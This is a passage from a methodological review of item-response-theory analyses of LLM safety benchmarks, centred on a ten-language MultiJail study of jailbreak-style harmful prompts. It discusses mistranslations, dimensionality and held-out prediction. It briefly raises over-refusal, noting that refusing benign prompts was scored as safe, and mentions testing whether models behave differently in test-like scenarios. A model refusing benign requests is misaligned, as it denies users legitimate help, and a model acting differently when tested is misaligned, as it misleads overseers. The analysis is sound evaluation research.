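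A lack of DIF is also weak evidence for a goal. The researchers flagged no items when they compared closed models with open-weight ones, although the average pass rates were 0.776 and 0.507. DIF methods ignore any difference that θ accounts for, whatever θ measures. If readiness to refuse affects every item in the same way in both groups, no item will show DIF.

### Safety across ten languages

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea of DIF to languages. Their cross-language study used 315 prompts from MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests, in each of ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models, ran every prompt ten times and collected about 1.9 million responses. The probability of a safe response depends on

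α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here α is the prompt's discrimination, θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for a particular language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's overall difficulty, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. A large τ is a form of DIF.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations. This goes against the usual expectation that models are least safe in languages with little training data. The prompts with the largest τ tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons.

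Some of the large τ values came from mistranslated prompts. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm one. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the extreme cases they checked, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Disagreement between judges was also only weakly related to τ (rank correlation of about 0.10).

The data can't distinguish a language that makes every prompt harder from a set of prompts that are all harder in that language. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. In simulations, this worked well when the prompt-specific differences went in both directions. When half of the prompts were harder in other languages and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were unsuitable, compared with the 50% expected from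 random choice. A propensity battery that compares test-like and ordinary scenarios using items presumed to be stable would have the same weakness.

The researchers conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional and that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests through a shared mechanism. On MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31 against their threshold of 3, which they call borderline.

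The choice of models may have increased the first eigenvalue. Eight of the 61 configurations were non-reasoning Grok models, which were much less safe than the rest. Their average θ was −0.36, compared with 0.92 overall. The difference between these and the other models could account for much of the first dimension. The researchers also fitted their item response model to the 16 base models alone and found almost the same safety ranking, but that fit doesn't test how many dimensions there are.

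Prediction was also less reliable for new model families. When the researchers held out a language, their item response model achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, while simpler methods based on language averages did no better than chance. When they held out a family of AI models, a table of average safety rates for each prompt and language did better than the item response model (0.863 versus 0.834).

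Even if the prompts measure a single dimension, that dimension may be readiness to refuse. Native speakers noticed that one prompt, about preventing credit card fraud, seemed benign. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of all 315 English prompts, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. Refusing those prompts still counted as safe. Adding clearly harmless prompts in the same ten languages would show whether the models with the highest θ are better at recognising harm or just refuse more.
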